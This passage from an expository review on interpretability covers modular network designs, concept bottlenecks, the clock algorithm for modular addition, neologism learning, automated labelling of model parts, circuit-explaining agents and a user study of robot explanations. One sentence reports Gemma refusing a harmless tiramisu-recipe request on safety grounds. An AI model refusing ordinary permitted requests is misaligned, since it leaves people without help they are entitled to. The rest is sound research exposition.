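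AlKhamissi and colleagues, who located the language units described earlier, also designed a model whose experts correspond to brain networks. Each layer has four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A small labelled dataset gives the experts their initial roles, which can change when the whole model then trains on ordinary data.

Two other designs encourage narrow experts without specifying what each should specialise in. Monet has about 262,000 tiny experts per layer, so each can in principle handle something very specific. MoE-X keeps most neurons within its experts inactive and favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

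| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Still to be tested | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Labelled text changes only the chosen weights | Whether the ability also exists elsewhere, and what else the chosen part does | Probably some, since fewer weights learn from labelled text |
| Brain-aligned experts | Four experts per layer | Whether each expert keeps its initial role | Little, according to its designers |
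| Monet | Very many small experts | Whether each expert has a single function | Little compared with dense models of the same total size |
| MoE-X | Routing that favours sparse activity | Whether the active neurons have clear meanings | Little compared with dense models |

None of these guarantees is a functional definition, so these parts need the same ablations as experts in ordinary models.

### Known and unknown concepts

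A language model from the company Guide Labs offers a stronger guarantee, but for only one step of the computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learns by filling in hidden words. Between its last transformer layer and its output matrix is a module that divides the model's internal state into concepts. Some are known concepts with names, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", while an unknown part holds information that the names don't cover. The score of each possible word is a sum:

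score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

Suppose "goal" has a score of 3.0, of which "sports" contributes 2.1, other known concepts 0.2, the unknown part 0.5 and the remainder 0.2. Removing "sports" from the module must then lower the score by exactly 2.1. The model calculates its answer from these contributions, so nobody has to train a probe or estimate the effect.

The team needed labelled text to train the known concepts, so it used an annotation system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them.

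The names can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give an example of *concept leakage* in which a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. Removing it would still change the scores by the predicted amount, but people would misunderstand why. Researchers therefore have to test whether each name describes what its concept encodes, and check how much of each score comes from named concepts. An exact sum explains little if most of it is unknown or left over.

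The module also doesn't explain how the model decided that "sports" was relevant. The transformer layers before it make that decision, and they contain most of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. In terms of the earlier tests, the design shows how a concept directly affects the output, but it doesn't explain the concept's inputs or the computation that produces it.

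Steerling-8B's design does make one kind of ablation more reliable. The model was trained on text with hidden words, so researchers can hide a word to measure its influence without giving the model input unlike its training data.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The models also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't directly measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

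## Do the names given to modules tell people what the modules do?

The known concepts in Steerling-8B have names before training, but those names can still mislead. In most models, researchers have to name the parts after training. If they can't find a good name for a part, it may have several unrelated functions, or it may have one function that people lack the concepts to describe. These cases are easy to confuse because in both, the part responds to inputs that seem to have nothing in common.

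### A network that adds by turning clock hands

The best-known example of an unfamiliar function comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the other 70% correctly.

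A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead treats each number as a position on a circle and adds the angles. We can follow the method on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, by adding 8 and 7. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 |
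| 7 | 210° | −0.87 | −0.50 |

Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 hours. This is correct, since 15 hours is 3 hours past a full turn. The network never has to subtract the full turn, because 450 degrees has the same cosine and sine as 90 degrees.

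To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds, and adds up their scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second hand that turns five times as fast is already a great help:

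| Candidate | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the base frequency. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance, but removing everything else reduced the error by 70%.

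A researcher would find it hard to get this description from a list of inputs. An idealised neuron that follows the cosine at speed 42, for example, is most active when the sum, modulo 113, is 0, 35, 43, 70 or 78. The list includes 35 because a hand at speed 42 is almost back at its starting point after 35 hours, since 42 × 35 is 13 full turns plus one step. A researcher who didn't know this would see numbers that look random, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

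### Could anyone have guessed the method?

The task itself contains no reference to circles or waves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on this work, Nanda recalls noticing that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular patterns. This observation prompted the use of a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. In a later review of the original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda called the algorithm "unexpected".

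Some mathematicians found it less surprising. A short remark on the subjective mathematical naturalness of the algorithm, posted on LessWrong, points out that the network receives each number as one of 113 separate switches, not as a quantity. For inputs in this form, addition is an operation called convolution, and Fourier waves are essentially the only basis in which every convolution becomes simple multiplication. One commenter doubted that this explains everything, because addition without wraparound is also a convolution and networks seem to learn it differently. But the commenter also reported that somebody had come up with the algorithm independently when asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer.

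A few people who already knew the relevant mathematics could have guessed it, but most people wouldn't have. So whether a module has a function that people can state depends partly on who examines it.

Researchers can miss a pattern in a network when they look with the wrong concept. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, repeated the analysis after putting the numbers in a different order. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons each had more than 85% of their wave energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

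The new order comes from writing each number as a power of 3. A smaller example, modulo 7, shows why this helps:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is right, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. This method replaces multiplication with addition, so the network can use clock hands again.

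Nguyen took this order from the mathematics of the task and didn't fit it to the network, and the same order worked for nearly every neuron. The result is therefore less open to the objection that a clever enough reordering could make any network look tidy, as flexible mappings do in causal abstraction. The evidence is still weaker than for addition, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activity, without ablations. The neurons probably seemed to lack clear functions because the right concept was missing. Failing to describe a part is therefore weak evidence that it has no single function.

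Even a well-understood network can have more than one good name. Other researchers had found networks that average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. They named the angle-adding method "clock" and the averaging method "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, in which each speed narrows down the possible answers. On a 12-hour clock, a hand at speed 3 points in only four directions, so it gives the remainder after division by 4. A hand at speed 4 gives the remainder after division by 3. If those remainders are 3 and 0, the answer is 3. No speed divides 113 exactly, so each hand there picks out a set of roughly equivalent answers, and several hands together leave one. "Adds angles" and "narrows down the answers" can both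 be true of the same network, but only the second shows what clock and pizza networks have in common.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for the concepts that models use. An existing word can make a machine concept seem more familiar than it is. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity partly matched what people mean by positive and negative feeling. A new name would remind people that the match is imperfect. The paper also cites a study that extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine concepts if they are already close enough to understanding them.

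One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, researchers had the model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's scores for its new answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for ones that were "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which suggests that it gives refusals low scores.

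Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also answer several objections. One is that existing words are enough, since a long description can always replace a new word. They accept that this may be possible, but think it would be as awkward as describing a house each time instead of saying "house", and that the description would be harder to combine with other words. Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect models to share fewer of them once they surpass people, as AlphaZero did. Others would rather map every circuit. The reply to them is that biologists have mapped all the connections in a worm's nervous system and still don't understand it.

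The objection about existing words has some force in the case of modular addition. People already had the words they needed to explain the algorithm, such as "angle" and "clock hand", before anybody discovered it. New names can also hide something, as "clock" and "pizza" did if McCracken and colleagues are right. A word that changes a model's behaviour doesn't identify the part responsible, because the model could respond to it through many different parts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

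In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery or short answers. They asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples used in training, and the descriptions closed 83%. This is good evidence that the descriptions were mostly accurate, although the description of a word that made the model use "like" more often closed only 32%.

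Some of Gemma's synonyms worked even though they made no sense to people. For a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", Gemma's suggestions included "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median response length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Two models can therefore share an association that people don't have, which matters when one model writes labels and another checks them.

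### How models label parts and grade the labels

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of parts by hand, so researchers usually use language models to do it, as Herbst and colleagues did for experts. One model, the explainer, writes a label based on the texts that activate a part most. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict which new texts activate the part.

The resulting score measures only how well the label predicts when the part is active. A label for the idealised neuron at speed 42 could list the sums 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78, and a scorer could use it to predict the neuron's strongest activity perfectly. But a neuron in a network that had memorised the answers for those sums could get the same label and score. To find out which computation a neuron performs, researchers need to look at its output and intervene on it.

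Scores also depend heavily on the texts that don't activate the part. Suppose a part is active only on French legal documents, which make up 1% of all texts, and the explainer labels it "French text". Of the remaining texts, 5% are French but not legal, and the scorer wrongly predicts that the part is active on all of them.

| Test | Active texts | Inactive texts | Wrong "yes" answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
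| Equal numbers, inactive texts chosen at random | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Equal numbers, inactive texts all in French | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Texts in their natural proportions | 100 | 9,900 | 495 | 0.29 |

The label and the scorer are the same in every row. The first test rarely includes a text that could show that the label is missing the word "legal", so the label seems almost perfect. In the second, every inactive text is of this kind, and the label does no better than answering "yes" every time. In the third, most of the texts that fit the label don't activate the part. A label's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the inactive texts.

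### Agents that run their own experiments

A language model that can run experiments might do better than one that only reads examples. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers for which correct explanations were available. Each transformer carries out a short program, such as sorting a list or finding what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An earlier project had trained the transformers so that particular parts carried out particular steps of the program. Together, their circuits have 163 parts.

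The agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, it records the part's activity, proposes a function, writes code for an ablation or patching experiment, and decides whether the result supports the proposal. It can try up to three proposals per part. It then assigns the part to one of five general roles, describes its specific job, and says what the whole circuit does. Two other language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

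| Model running the agent | Correct role | Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents were much better at naming a part's general role than at describing what it did. Qwen chose the right role for two thirds of the parts but earned only a quarter of the available marks for its descriptions. The role scores are less impressive because 72 of the 163 parts have the role "mapper", so an agent could get 44% right by always giving that answer.

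Most of the agents' success didn't depend on causal tests. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing the steps. It identified the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, but ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain. An agent can often guess what a small program does from a few inputs and outputs. The explanation may then be correct, but the agent has no evidence that the parts work as it says.

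The ranking changed on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's, and only 1 of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small transformers. Gemini often assumed that a part caused the answer because its activity was related to the answer. This was a single circuit with ten parts, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, it shows that a good score on small, artificial circuits doesn't guarantee good explanations of a real model. The agents also had an easier job than researchers usually do, since someone else had already located the circuits.

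### Do people understand modular explanations better?

A label should help people as well as be correct. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) compared modular and non-modular explanations of a robot that talks with small groups. At each turn, the robot decides whom to address and what kind of thing to say. A "flat" version chooses among ten combinations in one step. A hierarchical version makes a series of smaller decisions, such as whether to speak to one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and whether to ask a question or make a statement. The two versions predicted the right behaviour in recorded conversations about equally well.

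Twenty people took part in an online study and watched short clips of the robot. Each person saw explanations of both kinds.

| Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (mean) | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Clarity, usefulness and coherence (mean, 1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
| Preferred when shown side by side (of 80 choices) | 45 | 23 | Yes |
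| Predicting what the robot would do | About the same | About the same | No |

(In the side-by-side comparison, people chose both explanations 7 times and neither 5 times.) People clearly preferred the hierarchical explanations. According to the abstract, they also rated them as more helpful, but the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

The prediction result matters most for understanding. People guessed the robot's next move about as well with no explanation as with either kind. The earlier measure of an explanation's value subtracts how well people predict without it, so by that measure neither kind had any detectable value. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard, because several replies were often reasonable. The sample was also small, with only two predictions per person for each kind of explanation, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

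The study may also have made the two kinds of explanation too similar. For both, the researchers approximated the robot's network with decision trees and had GPT-5.4 turn the trees' steps into plain English. GPT-5.4 always wrote one section on whom the robot addressed and another on what it said, so even the flat explanations seemed to describe two separate decisions. And because the trees only approximate the network, people could have understood an explanation perfectly and still been wrong about how the robot decided.

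In a separate study, 12 people talked with the robot in pairs. They gave the hierarchical version higher average ratings on all six questions, including 4.00 against 3.42 for how appropriate its behaviour was, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The questions were about how the robot behaved in conversation, so the ratings don't show whether people understood it.

These results may not apply well to large language models. The robot's designers chose its levels, and a person labelled the training conversations with the same categories that appear in the explanations. People could therefore trust that "start a topic or respond" was a real decision in the hierarchical network. In a language model, researchers may have drawn a module's boundaries in the wrong place, and another model may have written its label from a few striking examples. The robot also makes only a few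 decisions per turn, while a token in a large language model can pass through hundreds of experts.

People's preference for hierarchical explanations could mislead them if the labels are wrong, because a neat account of separate modules may be convincing whether or not it is true. Researchers could check this by giving some people the correct labels for a model's modules and others the same labels assigned to the wrong modules. If both groups were equally satisfied with the explanation, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that they understood the model.
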